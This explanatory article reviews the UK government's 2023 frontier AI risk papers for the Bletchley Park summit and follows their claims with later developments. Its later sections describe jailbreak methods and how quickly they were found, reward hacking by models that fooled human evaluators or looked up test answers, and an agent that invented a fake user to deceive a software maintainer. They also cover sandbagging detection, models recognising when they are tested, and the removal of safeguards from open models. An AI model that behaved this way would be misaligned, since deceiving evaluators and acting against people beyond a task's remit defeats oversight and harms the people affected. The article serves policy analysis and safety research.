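# British frontier AI risk papers around the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

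## The 2023 summit and the papers published for it

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site in Buckinghamshire. Ministers met company executives, academics and civil society groups to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. On the first day 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. A week before the summit the government had published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, with two annexes. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the first annex, on future risks. The second covered security risks to 2025 and drew partly on intelligence assessments.

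### Why 2023, and who did the work

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited a warning from the week before, in which dozens of experts compared AI's danger to humanity with that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. It also ranked the UK third in AI, behind the United States and China, and argued that leaving the EU let the country act faster.

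Matt Clifford, one of two people Sunak chose to prepare the summit, gave MPs a more technical reason for it a week after it ended, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, for a rumoured $60 million. He expected the models of 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment. Greater spending had so far produced more capable models, but nobody could predict which capabilities they would gain, and by default the companies would offer them to almost anyone. Clifford wanted governments to confer before those models arrived, though he considered the misuse risk from existing models relatively low. His cost figure is uncertain, since the notes to the discussion paper cite a reported $50 million for GPT-4's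 computing alone and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that the model cost more than $100 million.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under Secretary of State Michelle Donelan, led the preparations. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people starting technology companies, and chaired the state-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency. His counterpart, Jonathan Black, was a former Deputy National Security Adviser and had been the UK's "sherpa", or leader's negotiator, for the G7 and G20. The government announcement *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* (2023) described their task as rallying the leading AI nations, companies and experts.

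Technical advice came from a small unit inside DSIT, which Sunak had announced in April as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it and reported to both Sunak and Donelan. The unit had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by the time of its first progress report (2023), in which Hogarth wrote that DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. Eleven weeks later he had a team and an advisory board, whose members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that Clifford became the board's vice-chair to connect the Taskforce's work with the summit's.

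GO-Science started work before any of the others, and before Sunak announced the summit. It consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for its annex, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023).

The main dates in 2023 run as follows.

- 7 June: Sunak announced the summit.
- 10 August: The government named Clifford and Black as the Prime Minister's representatives.
- 24 August: The government gave the venue and dates in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* (2023).
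- 4 September: The UK government (2023) set five objectives, the first of them a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and opened formal talks with other countries and some of the companies.
- 7 September: The Taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 25 September: The government published its introduction to the summit, which set the scope.
- 11 to 25 October: The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society held consultation events.
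- 16 October: The government released the programme.
- 25 October: The government published the discussion paper and its first two annexes. (The press release gives the date as 26 October, the day Sunak made a speech on AI risk.)
- 30 October: Hogarth published a second progress report, Hogarth (2023), with a research programme to show on the summit's first day.
- 1 November: Delegates held roundtables on risk and safety, and the governments issued the Declaration.
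- 2 November: The countries agreed to support an international "State of the Science" report, which Bengio would chair. Nine companies and a smaller group of governments agreed on safety testing of new models before release.

During the same month the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a permanent body for testing models.

### What counted as frontier AI

Developers train a foundation model on broad data at large scale so that they or others can adapt it to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) learns to recognise and produce language by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much cheaper round of training on selected data that gives the model a speciality or steers its behaviour. Alignment means bringing an AI system's goals and behaviour into line with what people want, but definitions differ on which people. The discussion paper's glossary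 refers to human values and intentions, a passage on fine-tuning in the same paper refers to the developer's values and the user's expectations, and Clifford spoke to MPs about the user's intentions.

The government defined frontier AI in its September scope document, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and kept the wording in the October papers. The term covered "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), gives the LLMs underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples, and warns that future frontier systems might rest on some other technology.

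The second half of that definition is a comparison and sets no threshold of computing power, cost or test score. GPT-4 belonged to the frontier in 2023 because it was among the best models then available, and it drops out once developers have released enough better ones. The government evidently meant "today's" to move with the field. If the word were instead fixed in autumn 2023, GPT-4 would remain the bar and more, cheaper models would clear it every year. In September the government promised work to establish where the frontier was and where it might advance to, and a week after the summit the minister for technology, Paul Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that the frontier was "constantly moving". This matters when checking the papers against later events, because a forecast about frontier AI in 2030 concerns whatever models lead the field by then, even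 though statements about what frontier AI could do in October 2023 concern GPT-4 and its rivals.

GO-Science itself made a mistake on this point. It adopted the government's definition, then wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy to "fully meet" it. But the most advanced models of the day automatically met the comparative half of the definition, because they matched themselves. Most likely, GO-Science was thinking of the other half and doubted that models which often failed at simple problems counted as general-purpose and highly capable.

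The wording was also new. Earlier in September the government had been defining frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" whose dangerous capabilities could be enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security", according to the technology news site UKTN (2023). Under that definition, one had to show that a model might be dangerous before calling it frontier AI, whereas the later one left the question of danger to research. Clifford told MPs that the definition of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue" before the summit process began, and usage has kept changing since. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Schiff, Newman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, without comparing them to the best models of the day.

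The government set the summit's scope with a diagram that sorted AI systems by how general and how capable or dangerous they were. The summit covered frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. (Narrow AI does one task or a small set of related tasks.) The summit excluded low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier" foundation models, which are general-purpose models less capable than the leading ones.

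The government therefore applied a different test to each kind of system. A narrow model was in scope if it was dangerous. A general-purpose model was in scope if it was near the top of the field, and one well below the top was excluded however people might use it. The test for general-purpose models is reasonable if danger rises with general capability and each new danger appears first in the leading models. It is weaker for older models that stay in circulation, because they remain as capable as they were before newer models overtook them.

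The government included narrow systems in the diagram because it could not predict how narrow or general the riskiest AI of the future would be, and because general systems might use narrow ones as tools. The discussion paper covered less than the diagram. Its introduction excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. The paper still mentions some narrow systems, as its glossary has an entry for biological design tools and its notes cite the AlphaFold research.

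### Two risks in September, three headings in October

The agenda was still loose when the government announced the venue in August. An unnamed official expected the summit to touch on election misinformation and the use of AI in warfare, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Britain will host AI summit at WW2 code breaking centre* (2023). A month later, the September document narrowed the agenda to two categories of risk. The first was misuse, where AI helps a "bad actor" to carry out a biological or cyber-attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. The second was loss of control. The government said only that this risk arises from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". The October press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), explained more clearly that systems might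 act autonomously in ways that do not fit those intentions or values.

The government left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to existing international processes and each country's domestic policy, which it said were the best places to deal with them. It said it did not mean to minimise these issues. The international processes it listed were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. For Britain, it listed its own white paper on AI regulation.

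The government gave two reasons for the choice. The first was that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier. But the government conceded in the same document that frontier systems also carry the wider societal risks, so this reason does not separate the two groups very well. The second was that a two-day meeting of around 100 people should not repeat what other bodies were already doing. This reason is stronger, provided those bodies were dealing with the wider risks as they arise in frontier systems.

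Later documents dropped warfare as a topic. The September document refers to misuse by "non-state actors", and the annex, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, excludes military risks altogether.

Societal harms returned within weeks, in the government's summit programme of 16 October, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The programme had four roundtables on risk, covering misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these included election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. The discussion paper, published nine days later, grouped risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. When the government updated the September text on 31 October, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it kept the focus on two risks.

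The consultation in between probably changed the government's mind to some extent. On 31 October the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of that consultation, credited business, academia and civil society with having "helped shape the conversation". Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence beside him, remembered it differently. Clifford told MPs that the organisers took "a quite broad view" going into the summit and that he counted bias as a safety risk. Mian thought the supposed split between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold". The idea that the view was broad from the start fits the programme well enough but is hard to reconcile with the September document. Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments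 had not settled whether bias and unequal economic effects belong under "safety" at all.

### The papers and their standing

Formally, none of these papers was government policy. In the acknowledgements to the discussion paper, the government stated that the paper did not represent a policy position or the views of the outside experts who had commented on it. It repeated the policy disclaimer on the web page that holds the documents. GO-Science put "Not a statement of government policy" at the top of its own paper, Annex A, and added that the paper set out no policy responses. Annex B, the security assessment, has no such notice at the top.

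Ministers still presented the publication as important. Donelan called it a "watershed moment" and said the UK was the first country to summarise the risks formally. Three months later, in *AI Safety Institute*, Ian Hogarth (2024) called it an "unusual decision" because the material included previously classified information. The disclaimers limit what readers can conclude from the papers. They are evidence of what officials and their advisers thought worth presenting to other governments in October 2023, and they did not commit the UK to anything. In the chair's statement of 2 November, the UK government called the discussion paper "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks.

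Before the summit, the government also published an overview of emerging safety practices at AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded with their own safety policies.

GO-Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 and presented them in Annex A. The government did not add the full version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), to the set as Annex C until 28 April 2025. Officials were already using the scenarios by then. In an updated set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science wrote that departments across government had used the originals widely and still asked for them regularly.

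## How the discussion paper was written and what evidence it used

*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's main discussion paper, names no individual authors. The acknowledgements in the PDF edition thank eight outside reviewers and no officials. The lack of named authors caused some confusion. GO-Science wrote only Annex A, for which it consulted experts of its own, but the headline of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of scientists' comments for journalists, credited it with the paper.

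DSIT officials presumably drafted the main text with help from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had nearly all of the department's technical expertise on frontier models. The Taskforce reported that its team had 150 years of combined research experience by 30 October, up from three in June. But neither of its progress reports lists the paper among its work.

### The reviewers and the later update

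Two of the eight reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, already sat on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Three worked for companies that build or distribute models: Sara Hooker ran Cohere's research lab, William Isaac was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Irene Solaiman led policy work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Alexander Babuta headed a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and John McDermid, of the University of York, specialised in the safety of critical software.

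The eight held a wide range of opinions, but that shows little about what any of them thought of the finished paper, since the UK government stated that they "only provided comments for consideration". The government did not publish the comments or say which ones it had accepted. None of the eight seems to have described the exercise publicly since. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London who had advised on the GO-Science paper, told the Science Media Centre that the reports synthesised the literature well. She wanted more academics from language technology and social science involved in the next steps.

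Two of the reviewers, Bengio and Narayanan, later worked on a larger review of the evidence. Bengio chaired the summit's "State of the Science" report, with advice from a panel of countries' representatives. The UK government limited the report to summarising existing research. Narayanan contributed to it, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The UK government recorded that people at the October consultation events had asked for a similar synthesis of the evidence available worldwide, and noted that their range of views showed how little agreement there was.

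The web edition of the discussion paper is marked "Updated 28 April 2025", but the UK government's update log shows only one change since publication, the addition of Annex C. The evidence in the main text has not been updated since October 2023, and the notes still list some sources as "forthcoming".

### The argument that progress would continue

The drafters based their forecast on three inputs to AI development: computing power, data and algorithms. They linked these to capability through scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. Given the computing power and data used to train a model, the formulas predict its error at guessing the next word. These predictions had held over many orders of magnitude, and models that guessed the next word better also tended to score better on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. The drafters therefore expected average performance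 to keep rising if developers kept adding computing power and data. They also said that algorithms, spending, hardware and improvements made after training could each drive progress independently, so a bottleneck in one was unlikely to stop progress overall.

The UK government wrote in the discussion paper that the amount of compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over a decade, or nearly sixfold every year. A note to the passage attributes the growth to spending on compute, which roughly tripled each year, and to the price of compute, which fell by about 30% a year. Together those rates give growth of about 4.3 times a year, or roughly 2 million times over ten years, which is about a twenty-sixth of the government's figure. The two figures describe different trends, probably because the component rates cover a more recent period or because the 55 million compares a very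 small early system with a very large late one.

The discussion paper's evidence on algorithms was weaker than its wording suggests. The drafters wrote that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year, in both vision and language models. The two published studies they cited were mainly about computer vision. For language models, which were the subject of the paper, they relied on a forthcoming analysis by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They cited another paper, *Will we run out of data?*, both for the growth in training data of more than 50% a year and for the warning that developers would eventually need more data than the internet could readily supply.

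The drafters thought the pace of scaling would be hard to sustain past 2030 without new approaches, partly because a single training run would cost "hundreds of billions of pounds". Note 89 gives their calculation, which triples a reported $50 million for GPT-4's compute every year for seven years to reach $150 billion. But tripling $50 million seven times gives about $109 billion, or some £90 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Reaching $150 billion would take growth of about 3.14 times a year, so the drafters may have used unrounded inputs. An eighth year of tripling gives $328 billion, which fits the phrase in the text. The error therefore changes the date at which costs reach a given level by less than a year, and does not undermine the argument.

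The argument has a bigger gap between average performance and particular abilities. The drafters acknowledged that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would gain. They cited one paper that found abilities appearing suddenly at a certain scale, and another on whether such jumps were a "mirage". In comments to the Science Media Centre, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, attributed the apparent new skills to memory, linguistic ability and "in-context learning", the ability to complete a task from a few examples. He concluded that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities, that size alone was unlikely to produce them, and that people could therefore deploy the models without fear of an existential threat.

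The drafters cited his research only for the point that models often solve hard problems with crude rules of thumb, and the paper does not include his conclusion about danger. The claim that language models do not reason no longer holds for later systems. The narrower claim about size is harder to test, because developers changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

### Surveys on human-level AI

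The discussion paper used three surveys of machine-learning researchers, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents, as evidence on when human-level AI might arrive. It reported that the median respondent in "some surveys" saw a greater than 10% chance of it by 2035. About 20% of the people approached answered the first two surveys, and 17% answered the third. The organisers of the first two checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and found no significant bias. A difference they did not measure could still have biased the results, for instance if researchers who took human-level AI seriously were more willing to reply.

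Right after this, the UK government wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. A researcher who puts the chance at 15% by 2035 could agree with both statements, even though they seem opposed. The drafters wanted to justify research and preparation, and a 10% chance of a danger within twelve years is easily enough for that, even if it is too low to forecast that AI will reach this level.

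The discussion paper also warned that AI might speed up its own development by writing code and creating training data, leaving less time to prepare. It gave no date for this, and most of its other forecasts are similarly vague. It said rapid progress was "likely to continue for several years" and advanced general-purpose agents could arrive "in the not too distant future". The first forecast has come true, but the second would be hard to prove wrong at any date. Five days later the Frontier AI Taskforce was more specific, expecting that in the first half of 2024 a few companies would finish training models that could bring another significant jump in capability.

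### Agents in 2023 and in 2026

An AI agent takes a long series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. In 2023 developers usually made one by wrapping a language model in a "scaffold", a program that prompts the model to write a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser and has it carry out the plan step by step. The best-known example was AutoGPT. The discussion paper said that such agents failed at most tasks because they "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct". It listed a few successes: finding information online, organising parties in a simulated town, playing survival games such as Minecraft, and helping to synthesise chemicals.

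The notes describe a test in which ARC Evals, a nonprofit that worked with the Taskforce, tried four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles, failed to identify a company's recent hires, and struggled to operate many websites and programs.

That description was fair for its time, but it has dated faster than anything else in the paper. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the Taskforce's successor, put AI models' success rate on hour-long software tasks below 5% in late 2023 and above 40% two years later. By late 2026, agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at leading AI companies.

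The drafters foresaw the direction that work on AI agents would take. They listed likely remedies for unreliability over long tasks, including better memory, more training data from long tasks, and scaffolds that help an agent notice its own mistakes. They also named training models directly as agents as a promising line of research, which developers later pursued. But they used "advanced general-purpose agent" to mean a system that does most economically valuable work better than human experts, which is a much higher bar than doing software work well.

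### What the 279 notes contain

The paper has 279 notes for a fairly short text. Sorted by the first source in each, they divide roughly like this.

| First source in the note | Number of notes |
|---|---|
| Research papers, preprints and technical reports | 150 |
| Think tanks, charities, consultancies, security firms and blogs | 40 |
| News and magazine articles | 30 |
| Companies' announcements, system cards and similar material | 20 |
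| Governments, regulators and international bodies | 20 |
| Definitions, asides and cross-references | 20 |

Developers supplied more of the evidence than the fourth row suggests, because their own staff wrote many of the research papers. Of the two papers behind the scaling laws, one came from OpenAI and the other from DeepMind. The drafters cited the ability of Google's PaLM to explain new jokes as evidence that models reason in general ways, and their main source was Google's own announcement. The notes on memorisation and crude rules of thumb cite research papers.

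The mix of sources also varies widely by subject. In the passages on why AI systems are hard to make safe and test, nearly every note cites research first. In the passage on cyberattacks, only about four of the 28 notes do. The rest begin with sources such as news stories, security companies' blogs and government surveys. This is partly because firms that find new malware report it on their own websites, but it leaves the reader relying on companies that sell protection against the threat they describe.

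The count also overstates the number of separate works. The drafters cited OpenAI's WebGPT paper three times, each with a different author and year, and listed a paper on robotic chemistry under Gomes in one place and Boiko in another. These inconsistencies suggest that several people compiled the notes quickly and nobody merged them. Ten notes cite work that had not yet appeared.

Six of those ten are in the biology passage, which has notes 193 to 208. They all cite one report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. In five it is the only source. The claims that depended on it alone were:

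- experts disagree about how much AI will add to biological risk;
- frontier models can give tailored scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions that someone could exploit;
- existing models have some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments;
- future models may make instructions easier to follow, with images and video, and may automate more of the work;
- significant barriers remain for novel laboratory work.

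Those are most of the important judgements in the passage, including the reassuring ones, and readers in October 2023 could not check any of them. The other ten notes support narrower points. Three cite ChemCrow, a system that gives a language model chemistry tools, and several describe specialised protein-design models. One cites a single study for the statement that "studies have shown" that models may explain how to acquire dangerous materials.

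The UK government wrote, without a citation, that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to what a person could find with a web search, because studies did not yet control for this. This is the most important sentence in the passage. Without such a comparison, a model's ability to give correct instructions is weak evidence of how much danger it adds. The government was right to point this out, and it weakens much of the evidence cited just before.

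Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that the discussion paper featured "our report" on AI-enabled biological attacks, most likely the Nuclear Threat Initiative's. She was pleased with the government's framing. She also thought that frontier models posed less risk for the moment than models built for specific tasks in biology. The paper's introduction had set aside narrow systems of this kind.

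### How the drafters hedged

In the introduction, the UK government acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and wrote that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks and concludes that doing further research is necessary". The subtitle states the same conclusion. Because the paper focuses on evidence for risks, it cannot serve as a balanced estimate of how large they are, and it works better as a case for further research. The conclusion calls for research "regardless of likelihood", which is defensible when the proposal is only research but would be a poor basis for expensive regulation, where likelihood matters a lot.

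The hedging in the body of the paper is uneven. The drafters attributed almost every claim about loss of control to "some experts" and noted that others disagree. Even so, Stuart Armstrong of the startup Aligned AI summarised this part for the Science Media Centre as a "bold claim" that AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. On cyberattacks, the drafters wrote without hedging that future AI "will increase the scale and speed of attacks". They also wrote that AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers, citing only Annex B, which drew partly on intelligence that readers could not see. The paper therefore used its firmest language where some of its evidence was least academic. Officials may well have had good private grounds for that language, but the notes do not include them.

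### Loss of trust as the "overarching risk"

In the introduction, the UK government called a loss of both public trust in AI and the technology's trustworthiness "the overarching risk", because people now and in the future would then permanently miss out on its benefits. It made this claim without a hedge or a footnote. The reasoning seems to be that if AI causes serious harm, or nobody can show that it is safe, people will refuse to use it and society will lose the medical, scientific and economic gains. The government said it was discussing the other risks to prompt action against them, so that Britain and others could have those gains in full.

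Taken literally, the ranking is strange, because the paper later reports that many experts feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of human control, which would be worse than going without a useful technology. The paper also gives no reason why distrust should be permanent, even though a later generation could change its mind about a safer product. Use of AI has grown a great deal since 2023.

The claim makes more sense as a reason for governments that wanted growth from AI to take its dangers seriously. Donelan made the same argument in the UK government's press release, saying that nobody could harness the benefits without tackling the risks. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* repeated it after the summit. The consultation also gave it some support, as contributors told the government that public scepticism and fear were holding back adoption, and that disinformation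 might "unjustifiably harm trust in the technology".

The word "unjustifiably" shows a problem with the original sentence, which confuses trust with trustworthiness. A government can increase trust through good publicity, but making AI more trustworthy requires getting developers to build better systems. Some users would be better off trusting AI less. The drafters themselves treated excessive trust as a danger, citing a Deloitte survey in which 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that it always produced factually correct answers, and 38% believed it was unbiased.

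## The six conditions said to make every risk worse

Before describing particular dangers, the UK government's discussion paper sets out six cross-cutting risk factors, conditions that could make several of those dangers worse at once. Its glossary gives the example of weak guardrails, meaning poor limits on what an AI system will do. These are a risk factor, and the "downstream risk" is that someone uses the system to carry out a cyber attack. Weak guardrails do no harm until someone exploits them, but they would help a fraudster or a propagandist as much as a cyber attacker, so a developer who fixes them reduces several risks together.

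The paper claims only that the factors could aggravate "a number of particular risks", not that each factor aggravates every risk. It does not specify which factors aggravate which risks.

### Safe design in open-ended domains

Frontier models operate in what the government called open-ended domains. They have to respond to whatever users type, and developers cannot test them in every situation that might come up. A chess program, by contrast, faces only legal chess positions. Developers could restrict what a frontier model can output, but the government pointed out that this limits the model's performance and might make it uncompetitive.

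They described two ways in which systems go wrong in these settings. A system lacks robustness when it fails in situations unlike those in its training data. The specification problem arises earlier, when developers decide what to train for. Nobody can write a goal such as "be helpful" in code, so developers train the system to score well on a measure that stands in for the goal, and it may learn to satisfy only the measure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses small puzzles to test the two problems separately. In the robustness puzzles, the score also measures safe behaviour, so a model that scores better is safer. In the specification puzzles, a model can raise its score by behaving badly. Four recent models all came within two points of the estimated maximum of 45 on one of the robustness puzzles. This is encouraging, but the puzzle's tiny grid is very different from an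 open-ended domain.

The best-known example of the specification problem in the discussion paper's notes is a simulated robot hand described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). To train systems without writing out the goal, the researchers showed a person two short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which came closer to the task. A program then worked out the reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, that best explained the person's choices. The system practised until it scored well on that formula, while the person went on judging new clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements.

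The same method failed when the task was to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a firm grip on video, and the evaluators approved. Someone had to notice this before the researchers could fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers, later reviewed the UK paper. Developers went on to use the same basic technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots.

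The UK government's main evidence that models lack robustness was jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. In 2023, telling a model to begin its reply by agreeing was often enough. Researchers had also found ways to generate jailbreaks automatically. The government noted that thousands of published papers on robustness had not solved the problem for any kind of machine-learning model, including programs that play Go better than any human.

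Developers have since made jailbreaking harder in some areas. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily, and AISI saw much less progress elsewhere. It also found that more capable models were not reliably safer. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the work a company had put into its defences mattered most. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two of four leading models had withstood its attacks, while it had broken through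 the defences of each of the other two for under $300.

The specification problem, by contrast, has worsened, because better models find better ways to game their objectives. Developers now train coding models largely by rewarding them when their work passes a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that on hard tasks nearly every model tested looked for an existing answer instead of working one out. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut because they could find the answers in earlier training tasks. All but one of the models came from Chinese developers, so the finding is weaker evidence about American models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the change to the open-ended settings in which models work and to their ability to reason about how people will grade them. It concludes that developers can no longer treat such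 behaviour as a collection of separate bugs.

AISI ran into the problem itself in 2026. It had given AI agents internet access in a test of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents took "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. Christiano described what appears to be the same incident in a Toronto lecture that November, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). He said an agent had invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer of a software project that the agent's malicious code was acceptable. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who shared the stage with him, said that getting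 an AI to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended", a difference of which the robot hand was an early example.

### Evaluating black-box models

The UK government thought that designing a safe model and finding out whether a model is safe were both open problems. Programmers can predict much of what ordinary software will do because they write instructions for specific behaviours. AI developers specify only a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to ideas a person would recognise, so they can observe what a model does but have little understanding of why.

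One response is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out which internal calculations produce which behaviour. By October 2023, according to the paper, they had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models, which are far smaller than the models in practical use. A less demanding method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output, but several studies had found such maps unreliable or misleading.

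The other response is to give the model inputs and see what it does, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. If a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible prompts twenty units long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testers have to sample, and nobody has a reliable way to extrapolate from the prompts they tried to the ones they did not. Mathematical proof does not solve this problem either. Researchers can prove that some systems will not change their answer when an input changes very slightly. But a large change, such as putting the same question in another language, may be irrelevant to a person, while a tiny one may reverse the meaning, and nobody has written down which differences ought to matter.

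Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The drafters observed that users often discovered abilities that testing before release had missed, and that better prompts or tools could add more at little cost. If a model fails to help with a dangerous task in testing, the developer has learned only that it could not do so with the prompts and tools used. AISI likewise warned that its own results may understate what models can do at their best.

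Researchers have since made some progress in looking inside models. The AI Security Institute trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when it was deliberately doing badly on a test. The probes worked well on small models, on both easy and hard tasks. They were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex job with outside tools, as were monitors that read only the model's output and written reasoning. This is a problem because larger models are the ones people most need to check.

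Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a difficulty for behavioural testing that the main paper did not discuss. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Evaluators have far more experience and better methods than in 2023, but models have become harder to evaluate over the same period.

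### Tracking how people use models

The UK government gave three reasons for wanting to know how people use a model: to catch misuse, to notice malfunctions and to establish who is liable for harm. How much a developer can know depends mostly on how it releases the model.

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can copy, run and modify the model. The developer cannot then withdraw it. People can cheaply fine-tune the model to remove its safety features, and if they run it privately, nobody is likely to find out. A developer can instead keep the weights and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to the model and returns its responses. The developer can then monitor use, block an account or withdraw the model.

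The drafters saw benefits as well as risks in open release, calling it "essential for innovation" and for wider research, including research on safety. They also thought an API might make misuse easier in one respect, because using one takes less skill and fewer resources than running a model oneself. That is a fair point about casual misuse, but it matters less for a determined group with some technical staff, the sort that might attempt something catastrophic.

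Later tests by the AI Security Institute support the technical part of the argument. The institute found that users can easily remove an open model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies it no longer hosts. There was early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data could prevent a model from learning some dangerous skills.

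The added danger from open release also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders a few months to prepare, and that period is getting shorter.

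#### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent copying. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The paper's example was Alpaca, an open model that researchers trained on responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca picked up some of GPT-3.5's abilities but did not have the same safety features.

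Three years later, governments are in dispute over the technique. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of units of text from American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they found, and subtly alter the answers they gave to suspected copiers.

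They also called distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives reasons to doubt that. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can transfer selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer of the new model still needs a lot of computing power. The advisory also contains careless errors, such as listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was out by mid-2025, among the models that DeepSeek had copied by then to train R1 and V3.

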